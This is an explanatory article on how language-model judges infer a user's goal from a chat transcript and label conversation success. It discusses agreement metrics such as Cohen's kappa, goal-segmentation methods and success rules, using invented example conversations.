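# Using language models to infer what a user wanted from a full transcript and label whether the conversation succeeded

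## What a conversation success label is and how it is checked

A conversation success label is a judgment of whether a person who talked with an AI assistant got what they wanted. Developers use these labels to find where a product fails, and researchers use them to report how often AI succeeds at people's tasks. There are too many conversations for people to label by hand, so a language model usually does it. The model reads a finished conversation, infers what the person wanted and labels whether they got it. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used a model to do this for nearly a million conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

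Suppose a user asks an assistant for a spreadsheet formula that switches dates from American to European order, and the assistant gives a correct one. The user replies that the invoices still come out in the wrong order, and the assistant accurately explains how to sort by a column. The user asks whether another spreadsheet program handles dates better, and the assistant compares the two fairly. The user writes "ok thanks" and leaves. Although every reply answers the message before it, the user still doesn't have the list of invoices in date order that they wanted, because half the dates are stored as text and the assistant never asked about that.

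The transcript is the complete text of such a conversation. A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply. The opening request is what the user asks for in the first message, here a formula. The inferred goal is a statement of what the user wanted overall, which a model or a person reconstructs from the transcript. Here it would be something like "get the invoices into date order". The judge is the language model that reads the transcript and labels it. An annotator is a person who labels the same transcript for comparison with the judge's label.

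A conversation-level label is one verdict on the whole conversation, such as completed, partially completed or not completed. Hicke and Tomlinson define completion as whether the user's primary intended task is complete by the end of the conversation. By that definition, the invoice conversation failed if the judge takes the task to be the sorted list, but succeeded if the judge takes it to be the formula.

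### Goal, satisfaction and reply quality

Whether the user's goal was met, whether the user was happy, and whether the answers were good are separate facts about a conversation. They are easy to confuse, and a label that mixes them is hard to interpret.

Reply quality is easy to measure because a judge can grade one turn at a time, but it is a poor guide to whether the user achieved their goal. *Mind the Goal* (Piskala, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation between an employee and a workplace chatbot at Amazon that contains three goals: a policy question, a clarification about a project and a translation. Turn-level scores can make the conversation look successful even though the chatbot failed on the policy question and the project. In *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023), a model that predicted people's ratings of whole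 conversations from turn-level signals alone reached an F1 score (a measure of predictive accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.73. Adding conversation-level signals raised it to 0.81.

Satisfaction is how the user feels about a conversation, which can differ from whether it succeeded. A user can get exactly the train ticket they wanted and be furious that it took twenty minutes, or leave delighted with a confident answer that is false. In *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations*, a survey of nearly 250 sources, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat task completion, response quality and user experience as separate things to evaluate. They note that an assistant may answer each question correctly and still fail overall if its replies are confusing or inconsistent. Separate research estimates satisfaction, often using the user's thumbs up or down as the label, as Lin, Neville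 and colleagues (2024) do in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*.

### When someone writes the goal down first

For most of the history of dialogue research, the experimenter decided what the user should want. Walker, Litman and colleagues set out the method in *PARADISE* (1997) for spoken dialogue systems, such as a train timetable service. The experimenter gives the user a scenario, such as finding an evening train from Torino to Milano, and prepares a key that lists those details and the correct answer, the 8 p.m. train. After the conversation, the experimenter compares the details that the user and the system exchanged with the key. Success is the rate of matches over many conversations, corrected for the matches expected by chance.

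Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data for two systems. System A confirms details with explicit yes-or-no questions and matches the key on 79.5% of details. System B folds its guess into the next question and matches on 59%. After correcting for the 7.9% of matches expected by chance, the scores are 0.78 and 0.56, so A is better at the task. In a smaller invented sample, users nonetheless prefer B, with an average satisfaction of 3.5 against 2 for A on a scale from 1 to 6. Five of A's eight users got everything in the key and still gave a 3 or lower. Conversations with A averaged 27 utterances spent repairing misunderstandings, against about 10 for B. When the method fits weights to these data, repairs count roughly twice as much as task success in predicting satisfaction. The method measures success with the key and satisfaction with a survey, and neither score can replace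 the other.

The key later became a full written brief. For *MultiWOZ*, Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) collected 10,438 conversations between crowd workers, one playing a tourist and the other a clerk who could search a database. One sample brief tells the tourist to find a four-star hotel in the centre of Cambridge with free wifi, book it for three people for five nights from Monday and get the reference number. The tourist must then look for a moderately priced restaurant in the same area that serves Australasian food, and the brief tells them to switch to British food if there is none.

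Researchers score systems against these briefs with two measures, Inform and Success, which Nekvinda and Dušek define precisely in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (2021). A conversation passes Inform if, for every kind of service in the brief, the last hotel, restaurant or train the system offered meets the brief's constraints. It passes Success if the system also mentioned every detail the brief told the user to ask for, such as a phone number. Each score is the percentage of conversations that pass.

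Even with a written goal, researchers scored success in different ways. The scoring scripts work on text in which placeholders replace actual names, so they have to look up which restaurant the system might have meant. If several fit, the original method picks one at random, so a failed conversation can pass by chance. Other teams accepted a match if any restaurant the system had found fitted the goal. Nekvinda and Dušek re-scored 13 systems with a single script and concluded that the scores their developers had reported were not directly comparable. Newer work uses a language model to make the comparison. In *MAC* (2025), GPT-4o judges whether the assistant's final response fulfils every requirement in the written MultiWOZ goal.

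These scores also don't measure what happens on the way to the outcome. *TD-Eval* (Acikgoz, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the system recommends a restaurant in the second turn although its database search returned nothing. Later turns overwrite the mistake, so Inform and Success are both 100%. This is the reverse of the invoice conversation, because the system gave a faulty reply but still met the goal. Whether the conversation counts as a success depends on the labeling rule, but neither score would show a developer that the system had invented a restaurant.

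### What is missing when nobody wrote the goal down

Real users don't come with a written goal. Budzianowski and colleagues wrote in 2018 that systems built on conversations with no explicit goal are extremely hard to evaluate, and gave this as a reason for scripting their own conversations.

Ordinary transcripts don't come with a checklist of what the user wanted, as MultiWOZ conversations do. If a MultiWOZ goal specifies a four-star hotel, booking a three-star one is wrong. In an ordinary transcript, the user may never have mentioned stars, or may have mentioned them without caring much. Changes of mind are also harder to interpret. A MultiWOZ tourist who accepts British food is following instructions, but a real user who does so may have warmed to the idea or may have given up. The number of goals isn't fixed in advance either. Piskala and colleagues write that goals in their conversations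 "must be inferred and may evolve", so they have to decide where one goal ends and the next begins before they can label anything.

Sometimes the user has no goal to infer. Hicke and Tomlinson had people check a model's labels on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The conversations that the model had marked incomplete were largely ones without a concrete task, such as those where the user wrote only "Hi." The failure label was in effect picking out vague conversations, so Hicke and Tomlinson treat it with caution.

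A judge that has only the transcript must guess the user's goal and then whether the conversation met it, so a mistake about the goal carries over into the success label. In *DialFork* (2026), both the judge and the annotators see a statement of the user's goal along with the transcript. Good agreement in that setting is evidence that the judge can compare a conversation with a stated goal, but not that it can infer the goal itself.

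### Who could supply the true answer

To call a label right or wrong, someone has to know what really happened, and there are only a few candidates.

The user knows what they wanted better than anyone, and can report things the transcript doesn't show, such as that they solved the problem by phoning a colleague. But developers seldom get to ask, and users may not know that an answer is false. A person who asks about a tax deadline and receives the wrong date will report success if asked before they discover the error.

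An outside annotator can look up the tax deadline but doesn't know what the user intended. Research on web search, where the same problem came up much earlier, suggests that this makes the annotator's labels less useful. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022) cites a finding by Chouldechova and Mease that people who judge results for their own queries give more valuable assessments than people who judge results for someone else's. In *Why People Search for Images using Web Search Engines* (2017), annotators agreed well about a searcher's purpose when they read the searcher's own description of the situation, but agreed less when they saw only the queries. The paper concludes that queries alone do not fully reveal intent. *Evaluating the retrieval effectiveness of Web search engines* (2014) suggests that judges who don't know the intent may also be too generous. A transcript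 contains much more than a search query, so the problem is probably smaller for conversations, but it remains, and a language model judge has it too because it reads the same text as the annotator.

The remaining option is to check the label against a record of what happened afterwards. τ-bench, a test of customer service agents that Acikgoz and colleagues describe, compares the final state of the shop's or airline's database with the one correct outcome. Such a record shows whether the system issued a refund, whatever the assistant told the customer, but not whether the customer would have preferred an exchange. Most conversations, such as those about advice, explanations or email drafts, have no such record. τ-bench also searches for expected text to check that the assistant gave the user the required information, but in one case an agent passed despite telling a customer that there were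 12 T-shirts when there were 10.

In practice, developers mostly compare the judge's labels with annotators' labels. *DialFork* describes its judge as "an instrument calibrated against people, not a second ground truth", though the annotators' labels are not quite ground truth either.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest comparison is percentage agreement, the share of conversations to which judge and annotator give the same label:

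agreement = (both say success + both say failure) / all conversations

Two labellers who assigned labels at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts that part:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. For two labels, as *Beyond kappa* spells out, expected agreement comes from multiplying the two labellers' own shares:

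expected agreement = (judge's success share × annotator's success share) + (judge's failure share × annotator's failure share)

PARADISE uses the same formula for kappa but estimates chance from the key alone, by squaring the share of each value in it.

The correction for chance agreement can be large. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of paired answers with human preferences, and found that 85% agreement there corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

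Precision and recall look at one label at a time. For failed conversations, and taking the annotator as correct:

precision = failures that both report / all failures that the judge reports

recall = failures that both report / all failures that the annotator reports

One number is not enough to check a success label. For example, a judge and an annotator might label the same 200 conversations, almost all of which succeed.

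| | Annotator: success | Annotator: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 179 | 10 | 189 |
| Judge: failure | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Total | 189 | 11 | 200 |

The judge and the annotator agree on 180 of the 200 conversations, or 90%. Each labels 94.5% of them successes, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.945 × 0.945 + 0.055 × 0.055, or about 0.896. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or about 0.04. Each labels 11 conversations failures, but they agree on only one of these, so the judge's precision and recall on failures are both 9%. On successes, both are 95%. A program that labeled every conversation a success would agree with the annotator 94.5% of the time, more often than the judge does, but its kappa would be 0.

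With the same 20 disagreements but 90 shared successes and 90 shared failures, kappa would be 0.80. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows the same effect with two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes (88%) but had a kappa of only 0.18. When the paper rearranges the agreements so that the two answers are equally common, kappa rises to 0.77 while agreement stays at 88%. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that kappa can even fall below zero when labellers agree only on the common label.

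Some researchers conclude that kappa is unsuitable when one label is much more common than the others. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it for this reason and reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. The last two correct for chance agreement, but their corrections do not grow large when one label dominates. Acikgoz and colleagues also chose AC1, after nearly 90% of their human ratings fell on the top two points of a five-point scale. Kappa can indeed understate how well a judge performs. If only two of 200 conversations fail, and a judge catches both but wrongly flags ten others, its kappa is only 0.27. But PABAK and AC1 can overstate it. For the table above, PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89, although the judge missed ten of the eleven failures.

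*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends averaging the recall for the two labels, so that the rare label counts as much as the common one. This average is 0.52 for the table, where guessing would score 0.50, and 0.97 for the judge that caught both failures. The two recalls should probably be reported separately as well, since a developer looking for failed conversations mainly needs the recall for failures.

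Collot and colleagues' more basic objection to kappa is that it measures consistency with another labeller, when the aim is to measure accuracy. For conversations without a written goal, the objection also applies to recall and precision, because the annotator's label has to stand in for the truth. If the judge and the annotator both read "ok thanks" as a sign that the invoices were finally in order, all of these measures count the judge's label as correct, even if both are mistaken.

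## Working out what the user wanted from the transcript

In the invoice conversation the user's goal was hidden, but it never changed. Many users change what they want as they learn more, and the judge then has to decide which version of the goal counts. This invented conversation has six turns:

1. The user asks for a cover letter for a senior analyst post, and the assistant writes one.
2. The user mentions having one year's experience, and the assistant replies that the post needs five.
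3. The user asks what would suit them better, and the assistant suggests roles in the wrong city.
4. The user names their city, and the assistant lists three junior roles there.
5. The user asks for a letter for the second role, and the assistant writes one that still has the old job title.
6. The user points out the title, the assistant corrects it, and the user leaves without comment.

A person reading this transcript would probably conclude that the user wanted to apply for a job they had a chance of getting, though the user never says so. They ask for a letter, then for suggestions, then for another letter. The message that explains the change of direction mentions that they have one year's experience, but it contains no request. Four published procedures for inferring goals would give noticeably different answers for this transcript.

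### Summarizing the main task in one sentence

The simplest procedure is to ask the judge model for one sentence stating what the user wanted. At Microsoft, Hicke and Tomlinson prompted the judge to fill in three fields in order: a summary of the user's main task, an explanation of whether the chatbot completed it, and the label. The summary must give the task the user intends to complete, "and not the one the agent performs".

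This instruction matters because the assistant's work is easier to see in a transcript than the user's purpose. In the job conversation, a summary of the assistant's work would be "write cover letters and list job openings". The assistant did all of that, so it could hardly fail by this standard. If the summary described the user's task instead, it might be "apply for a job that fits one year's experience", and the judge would have to check whether the assistant helped with that.

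But the judge could also write "get a cover letter for a senior analyst post", which was the user's task in turn 1, or "get a cover letter for a job application", which leaves out the search for roles. All of these answers follow the instructions. The judge has to pick one because the instructions are to name the "main" task, and they include no rule for a user who changes their mind.

Hicke and Tomlinson also shorten long messages before passing them to the judge. They keep only the first and last 2,500 characters (about a page each) of any message over 5,000. They consider this enough to make the user's intent clear, and for most messages it probably is. But if the user had pasted a long job advert into turn 1, the line about five years' experience might have been cut.

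### Listing the user's intentions

A judge can list the user's goals instead of choosing one main task. *Conversation Completeness*, a metric in the chatbot-testing package DeepEval, uses a language model to extract the user's "high level" intentions from their messages and check whether the assistant satisfied each one. The score is the share it satisfied. For the job conversation, a reasonable list would be a letter for the senior post, suitable roles in the user's city, and a letter for the second role.

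The list includes secondary requests that a one-sentence summary would leave out. In DeepEval's example, a user asks a chatbot to reset a password and update billing details, but the chatbot only resets the password. The drawback is that the score depends on how finely the model divides the user's requests. The job conversation has four intentions if the model counts the corrected job title separately, but only two if it treats both letters as one intention. With one intention unmet, the score would be 0.75 for four intentions and 0.5 for two.

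It's also unclear how to treat the letter for the senior post, which the user received but had no use for. The software company Arize has a similar evaluator that lists requests the user withdrew but leaves them out of the verdict. This works well if the user writes "forget the senior job". In the job conversation, the judge would have to infer the withdrawal from the remark about experience and the question that follows it. The inference makes little difference here because the assistant had already written the letter. If the assistant had refused, whether the list contained a failure would depend on whether the judge decided the user had withdrawn the request.

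Galtea's *Conversational Completeness* is a version of DeepEval's metric on another testing platform, but its documentation describes a different first step, in which the model infers the user's original goal from the early part of the conversation. The model then checks whether the chatbot had met that goal by the end. In the job conversation, the goal would be the senior analyst letter, which the assistant delivered in turn 1, so the conversation would count as complete whatever happened in the next five turns.

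### Dividing the conversation into goals

Goal segmentation assigns every turn to a goal. Piskala and colleagues have the judge decide at each turn whether the user's message starts a new goal. The first turn always does. A later turn does if the user asks for something new rather than continuing or clarifying the previous request. Signs of a new goal include an unrelated question, a phrase such as "now I have another question" and a long pause. In the prompt, they instruct the judge to compare each user message with the one next to it.

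For the job conversation, the most natural answers are probably yes, no, yes, no, yes, no. That gives three goals of two turns each: the senior letter, the search for roles and the second letter. But the judge makes five yes-or-no decisions after turn 1, so there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to divide the conversation. At least two others are easy to defend. Turns 3 to 6 could be one goal, finding and applying for a better job, or all six turns could be one goal, applying for a suitable job.

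The choice can change the result a great deal. Under a strict rule that fails a goal if any reply in it is faulty, the wrong city in turn 3 and the wrong title in turn 5 give these success rates:

| Division | Goals | Failed goals | Goal success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 | 3 | 2 | 33% |
| Turns 1–2, 3–6 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Turns 1–6 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Piskala and colleagues assume that each goal occupies an unbroken stretch of turns. In the job conversation, the user returns to the cover letter in turn 5, but the method can't put turns 1 and 5 in the same goal without including the search for roles between them. Piskala and colleagues acknowledge that users sometimes return to an earlier topic or pursue two goals at once, and suggest that future methods could represent goals as a graph.

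Another limitation is that the judge never states the goal. For each turn, it records only whether a new goal starts, whether the reply succeeded and, if not, why. Two judges could produce identical records that group turns 3 and 4 under one goal, even if one inferred the goal as "find suitable roles" and the other as "find any role in this city".

People might not see the doubtful cases either. Piskala and colleagues take a majority vote of three models and send a case to human experts when all three disagree. Three votes on a yes-or-no question always produce a majority, so if the models vote on each boundary separately, no boundary reaches an expert, even when the vote is 2–1.

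### Keeping a running list

Coscia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *OnGoal*, describe a chat interface that tracks the user's goals during the conversation. They built it to help users follow their own progress, but a developer could run the same steps on a finished transcript. After each user message, GPT-4o does three things:

- **Infer:** it copies out every clause that is a question, request, offer or suggestion, and treats each as a goal.
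- **Merge:** it compares the new goals with the existing list. A new goal replaces an old one that it contradicts and combines with one that it resembles. The model keeps any goal that is unlike the others.
- **Evaluate:** it decides whether the assistant's reply confirms, contradicts or ignores each goal on the merged list.

On the job conversation, the first two steps might go like this:

| Turn | New goal | Operation | List after the turn |
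|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Letter for the senior post | Keep | Letter for the senior post |
| 2 | None | None | Letter for the senior post |
| 3 | More suitable roles | Keep | Letter for the senior post; suitable roles |
| 4 | Roles in the user's city | Combine | Letter for the senior post; suitable roles in the user's city |
| 5 | Letter for the second role | Replace | Letter for the second role; suitable roles in the user's city |
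| 6 | Correct job title | Combine | Letter for the second role with the correct title; suitable roles in the user's city |

The final list is close to what a careful reader would write, and the replace operation lets the model explicitly handle a change of mind. However, the result depends on a decision in turn 5, when the merge prompt contains only the old and new goals, without the conversation they came from. The user's remark about experience never gets onto the list because it isn't a question, request, offer or suggestion. The model therefore has to decide whether a letter for a junior role contradicts a letter for a senior one without any indication that the user isn't qualified for the senior role. If it keeps both, the final list includes a goal the user has abandoned.

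The evaluation step also needs changing for finished transcripts, because it compares every goal with the latest reply. The reply in turn 6 is a corrected letter, so the model would probably label the goal of finding roles as ignored, even though the assistant met it in turn 4. In the live interface, the user can remove a goal from evaluation by marking it as complete. Nobody does this in a finished transcript, so the developer would have to keep the results from earlier turns.

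Coscia and colleagues tested the interface with 20 people, who used a chatbot to write an article for two imaginary bosses with conflicting demands. Half used the full interface and half a plainer version. Those with the full interface rated the accuracy of goal inference at 4.1 out of 5 and merging at 4.0, but evaluation at 2.9. These ratings are useful because they come from the people whose goals the model was inferring, and they suggest that identifying what a user asked for is easier than deciding whether they got it. They are still weak evidence about hidden goals, because the researchers had loaded the six main goals in advance and participants rated each step as a whole instead of checking the inferred goals one by one.

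### How many goals a model finds

The most direct test of goal extraction comes from software engineering. Sharfuddin and Breaux (2025), in *Generative Goal Modeling*, used 34 interviews in which graduate students asked each other about websites and apps they used, such as those for email, online shopping and job hunting. The interviews contain 2,615 turns, but each turn is one person speaking, which is about half a turn as counted in assistant conversations. After each interview, the interviewer read the transcript and listed the goals the other student described. Sharfuddin and Breaux then had GPT-4o extract goals from the same transcripts and compared the two lists by hand.

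They matched 173 of the 249 human-written goals (69%) to goals that the model had extracted, and found no match for the other 76. The model also found 30 goals that the interviewers had missed. The paper reports a 62% match, which is 173 out of the 279 goals on either list.

The interviewers' lists contain errors too, so some of the model's apparent misses may not be misses. One interviewer listed "search songs by title", but the other student had talked about searching by keyword or by emotion. Sharfuddin and Breaux think the interviewer added the goal from their own knowledge. They attribute nearly all of the model's 30 extra goals to human oversight, but found no support in the transcripts for two of them. The model had based one on a complaint about not being able to read or save posts offline, and the other on praise for personalized playlists. A judge reading an assistant conversation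 could similarly mistake a remark for a request.

Sharfuddin and Breaux also compared two ways of showing the transcript to the model. In one, the model read the whole interview at once. In the other, it read four speaker turns at a time and moved forward by two, so that each excerpt overlapped with the next. The model also had to quote the phrases that supported each goal. These are averages over ten runs:

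| | Whole transcript | Moving window |
|---|---|---|
| Goals extracted | 346 | 353 |
| Supporting phrases quoted | 672 | 605 |
| Phrases that appear in the transcript | 84% | 94% |
| Goals supported by more than one turn | 6.5 | 13.5 |

The model found almost the same number of goals with both methods, but when given the whole transcript it quoted about 109 phrases that weren't in it, compared with 35 for the moving window. It also took more of its goals from the first three tenths of the interview and the fewest from the last tenth. With the moving window, the goals were spread more evenly, as they were in the interviewers' lists. A model judging assistant conversations with the same bias toward the beginning would favor the user's opening request.

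However, a moving window can separate a request from the context needed to understand it. In the job conversation, a window of four speaker turns would cover two full turns. The excerpt with turns 5 and 6 includes "the second role" but not the list in turn 4 that explains it, and no excerpt contains both the senior letter and the letter that replaced it. The window would help the model find each request, but a later step would still have to work out how the requests relate.

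The 69% figure may not carry over to assistant chats because it comes from requirements interviews. The interviewer asked what the other person wanted, and that person spent most of the conversation answering. Users of an assistant say much less about their purpose. On the other hand, an interview might contain a dozen separate goals to find, while many assistant conversations contain only one. The model was also a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and current models may well do better.

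### What users themselves say they wanted

The best way to test whether a model can infer users' goals from their conversations would be to ask the users what they wanted and compare their answers with the model's. No study from 2026 appears to have done this with ordinary assistant conversations.

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) addresses the most similar question, but uses planning puzzles instead of conversations. It tests whether language models can identify a person's goals when a robot knows only some of them. In a puzzle about stacking blocks, for example, the person might want block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4 and block 2 in hand, while the robot has only the instruction about block 5. The language model is given the person's plan and has to name the goals. An answer counts as correct only if it includes every goal and adds none, and the models had varied success. The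 experimenters can score this strictly because they chose the goals. The puzzles also have a fixed vocabulary of possible goals, which real conversations lack.

Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, used about 2,100 conversations in which participants described their goal in their own words and rated their satisfaction. This data would allow a direct test of inferred goals, but the paper uses the descriptions to predict satisfaction and doesn't compare them with inferred goals. One of its examples shows how far apart the two could be. A bored user asks the assistant to guess what they are watching on television. The assistant names the show, gets the episode wrong and, when the user asks again, says that it can't work it out. A judge reading the transcript might reasonably infer that the user wanted to identify the episode, but the user said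 they wanted "a casual conversation about what I was watching on tv".

### How general the goal should be

Even when the judge understands the user, it has to decide how broadly to state the goal. Each of these statements fits the job conversation:

- **Get a cover letter.** The assistant did this in turn 1.
- **Find a suitable role in the user's city and get a cover letter for it.** The assistant did this by turn 6.
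- **Get a suitable job.** The assistant could help with this, but no conversation could complete it.

The narrow statement leaves out most of what the user said, and under the broad one almost every conversation about work would count as a failure. A sensible rule is to choose the broadest goal that the transcript supports and that the assistant could meet within the conversation. Here, that goal is to find a role and get a letter for it. Requiring support from the transcript also stops the judge from inventing plausible goals, such as higher pay.

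People find it hard to agree on how narrow and broad goals relate to each other. Sharfuddin and Breaux each judged 50 pairs of goals, deciding whether one was a more specific part of the other. Their kappa was only 0.29. They then discussed their disagreements and wrote four rules. One rule was that a step in a process belongs under the goal of that process, so getting a cover letter belongs under applying for a job. On another 50 pairs, their kappa rose to 0.71. Developers who want consistent goal statements probably need written rules like these for both the annotators and the judge.

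GPT-4o also had trouble with these relationships, giving the right answer for 72% of 550 pairs. In 80 of its 153 errors, it failed to connect a specific goal with the broader goal it served. For example, it didn't connect frequent notifications about rain with timely and accurate weather information. A model with this weakness could correctly list both letters and the search for roles but fail to connect them with the broader goal of applying for a suitable job.

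Small changes to the prompt can also change how many goals the model extracts. When Sharfuddin and Breaux told the model to write goals in general terms, it extracted 353 goals with the moving window, compared with 279 without that instruction. The increase is surprising because one general goal can cover several specific requests. Developers should therefore check how a wording change affects the list of goals before they compare results across prompt versions.

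The level of detail in a conversation may also directly affect whether the judge labels it complete. Hicke and Tomlinson's judge tended to mark vague conversations incomplete, so they suggest that Bing Copilot's most active users may have a higher completion rate partly because these users describe complex tasks more concretely.

### When there is no concrete goal

When a user writes only "Hi", as some did in WildChat, there is no task to complete, and the judge should be able to say so. Hicke and Tomlinson's completion prompt doesn't allow this, because the judge must choose one of three completion labels. Their two annotators had the same choices and often disagreed about such conversations, with one calling them completed and the other not completed.

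A separate prompt in the same study sorts conversations into nine kinds of intent, including one for users who want to play or chat out of curiosity, boredom or humor, or to explore ideas without a specific goal. A developer could run this prompt first and leave conversations in that category out of the success rate, or report them separately.

The "no concrete goal" label needs limits because a judge could use it for any conversation that is hard to interpret. It fits when the user's messages don't identify any result that the assistant could deliver. It doesn't fit the job conversation, where the user never states an overall goal but each request points toward one. If the messages identify several possible results and the judge can't tell which one the user wanted, "unclear goal" is more accurate. The television conversation is a difficult case because the user asked specific questions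 but mainly wanted company. A judge with only the transcript might be justified in calling the goal unclear.

Gooding and Grefenstette found that users' satisfaction with troubleshooting conversations was highly sensitive to drift. In creative work and brainstorming, efficiency predicted satisfaction poorly, and users could be happy with a longer, less direct conversation. A judge that treats every departure from the original request as a problem would therefore rate brainstorming conversations too low.

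### Grouping goals across many conversations

Developers usually want to know which kinds of goals fail most often, so they need to sort inferred goals into categories. One way is to have a model create the categories as it reads, either reusing an existing category or adding a new one for each conversation. Soroka, Chopra and colleagues tried this in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025), using GPT-4.1 on 250 conversations from each of several collections. When they shuffled the conversations, the model produced different categories.

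The order matters because each new category becomes an option for every later conversation. The model may label the job conversation "writing help" if it comes after several requests for wedding speeches and complaint letters, but "job search" if it comes after questions about interviews and salaries. A developer could then see the failure rate for job searches change even though the conversations are the same. The categories can also be too broad to be useful. For a collection of shopping conversations, the model created only one category, "Online Shopping and Purchase".

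Soroka and colleagues' remedy gives most of the sorting to a clustering algorithm, which looks at all the conversations together:

1. A language model summarizes the user's goal in each conversation.
2. An embedding model converts each summary into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. The k-means algorithm groups the summaries by these numbers. It needs to know the number of groups in advance, so the developer deliberately sets it too high.
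4. A language model describes each group after reading ten summaries from inside it and ten from outside.
5. The method finds the two groups with the most similar descriptions, and a language model decides whether to merge them. This repeats until the model has declined to merge any of the remaining groups.

To compare two descriptions, the method converts them into lists of numbers as well, here called *a* and *b*, and calculates their cosine similarity:

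similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom adjusts for the overall size of the numbers. The closer the result is to 1, the more similar the descriptions are.

The groups were highly stable between runs on most of the collections. They were less stable for conversations about programming, which could be grouped by language or by type of question, and about business insurance, which could be grouped by task or by type of business. The job conversation is ambiguous in the same way, since it is about both writing and job hunting. A developer can reduce this ambiguity by specifying in the summary prompt which aspect of the conversation matters.

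Stable categories can still be wrong. The method assumes that each conversation has one goal, and that someone has already split any conversation with several. It also relies on the summaries from the first step. If the model summarizes the job conversation as "get a cover letter for a senior analyst post", clustering will group it with other cover letter requests every time, and the search for suitable roles won't appear in the results.

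### Why the goal should come before the verdict

The judge should write down the goal before it decides whether the conversation succeeded. A language model writes its answer in order, and each part can influence the next, so if the verdict comes first, the judge can pick a goal that fits it. For example, it could write that the user wanted a letter with the correct job title if it had already labeled the job conversation a success, or that the user wanted the senior post if it had labeled it a failure. This argument rests more on how language models work than on experiments that compare the two orders, but putting the goal first takes almost no extra work.

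Hicke and Tomlinson's prompt follows this order, with the summary before the explanation and the label. The judge still reads the assistant's replies before it writes the summary, so a good final reply might influence its idea of the goal. Showing it only the user's messages would prevent that, but then it couldn't tell what "the second role" in turn 5 refers to. A reasonable compromise is to make two requests. In the first, the judge reads the whole transcript and states only the goal. In the second, it receives that goal and gives the verdict.

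In the method of Piskala and colleagues, the judge alternates between identifying goals and labeling replies within a single answer. It decides whether turn 3 starts a new goal, labels the reply in turn 3, and then decides whether turn 4 starts a new goal. Its verdict on the wrong city could therefore affect where it draws the next boundary between goals. DeepEval normally lists the intentions before checking them, but it also offers a mode in which a separate model, Jev, answers three questions about the whole conversation, including whether the assistant satisfied every intention. Jev never lists the intentions, so a developer can't see which ones it inferred.

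A written goal also shows where a wrong label came from. Suppose the judge writes "get a cover letter for the senior analyst post" and labels the job conversation completed, but the user wanted something else. The label is correct for the written goal, so the developer needs to change how the judge infers goals, not the rule for success.

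## Deciding whether the conversation met the goal

After writing down the goal, the judge needs a rule for deciding whether the conversation met it. Suppose the goal of the job conversation is to find a suitable role in the user's city and get a cover letter for it. The assistant delivered both, but only after suggesting roles in the wrong city and putting the wrong job title on the letter. Depending on the rule, the same six turns score anything from 0% to 100%:

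| Rule | Result for the job conversation |
|---|---|
| The assistant met the opening request | Success, from turn 1 |
| The user had what they wanted by the end | Success, from turn 6 |
| Completed, partially completed or not completed | Completed |
| Share of the user's three requests met by the end | 3 of 3 |
| Every reply free of error, three goals | 1 of 3 |
| Every reply free of error, one goal | 0 of 1 |

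### The opening request and the final state

Checking only whether the assistant fulfilled the opening request is easy, because the first message usually states that request. Galtea's documentation describes roughly this rule, which is good enough for a product that people use for one question at a time. In the job conversation, though, the rule counts the conversation as a success because the assistant wrote the letter, even though the user couldn't get the job. The rule can also label a successful conversation a failure. If a user asks for flight prices, learns that the train is quicker and leaves with a timetable, they have what they need, but the rule counts a failure because the assistant never gave the prices.

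The final-state rule compares what the user has at the end with what they wanted, and ignores how they got there. This is probably what most people mean by success, and it is common when someone has written the goal down. In *SpeakRL* (2025), a MultiWOZ conversation succeeds only if the assistant has met every constraint in the user's goal by the end. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests AI agents on business tasks such as insurance claims, compares the final database with a reference version in all 507 cases. The agent can take any route to that result and can ask extra questions.

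The final state includes everything the user has received by the end of the conversation, so the judge should consider more than the last reply. In the job conversation, the last reply contains the corrected letter, but the list of roles came two turns earlier. In many other conversations, the last reply is only "you're welcome".

The main weakness of this rule is that it gives an assistant that solves a problem in two turns the same label as one that needs twelve. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark for deciding when an assistant should ask clarifying questions, scores the final outcome and reports the number of turns and their cost separately. High success with many turns may mean that the assistant asks too many questions, and low success with few turns may mean that it answers too soon. The same approach works for inferred goals. The job conversation would be labeled a success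 that took six turns and two corrections, which is more informative than "success" or "failure" alone.

### Completed, partially completed or not completed

Hicke and Tomlinson used a final-state rule with three labels. Their judge labels a conversation "not completed" if the chatbot made no substantive progress on the user's task, "partially completed" if it made progress but didn't finish, and "completed" if it finished.

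The middle category is useful for tasks with several steps. If the job conversation had stopped after turn 4, the user would have had a list of suitable roles but no letter for any of them, so "partially completed" would fit well. If it had stopped after turn 5, the label would be harder to choose, because the letter has the wrong job title and the definitions don't make clear whether the assistant finished the task. The user could fix the title in seconds, but might not notice the mistake before sending the letter.

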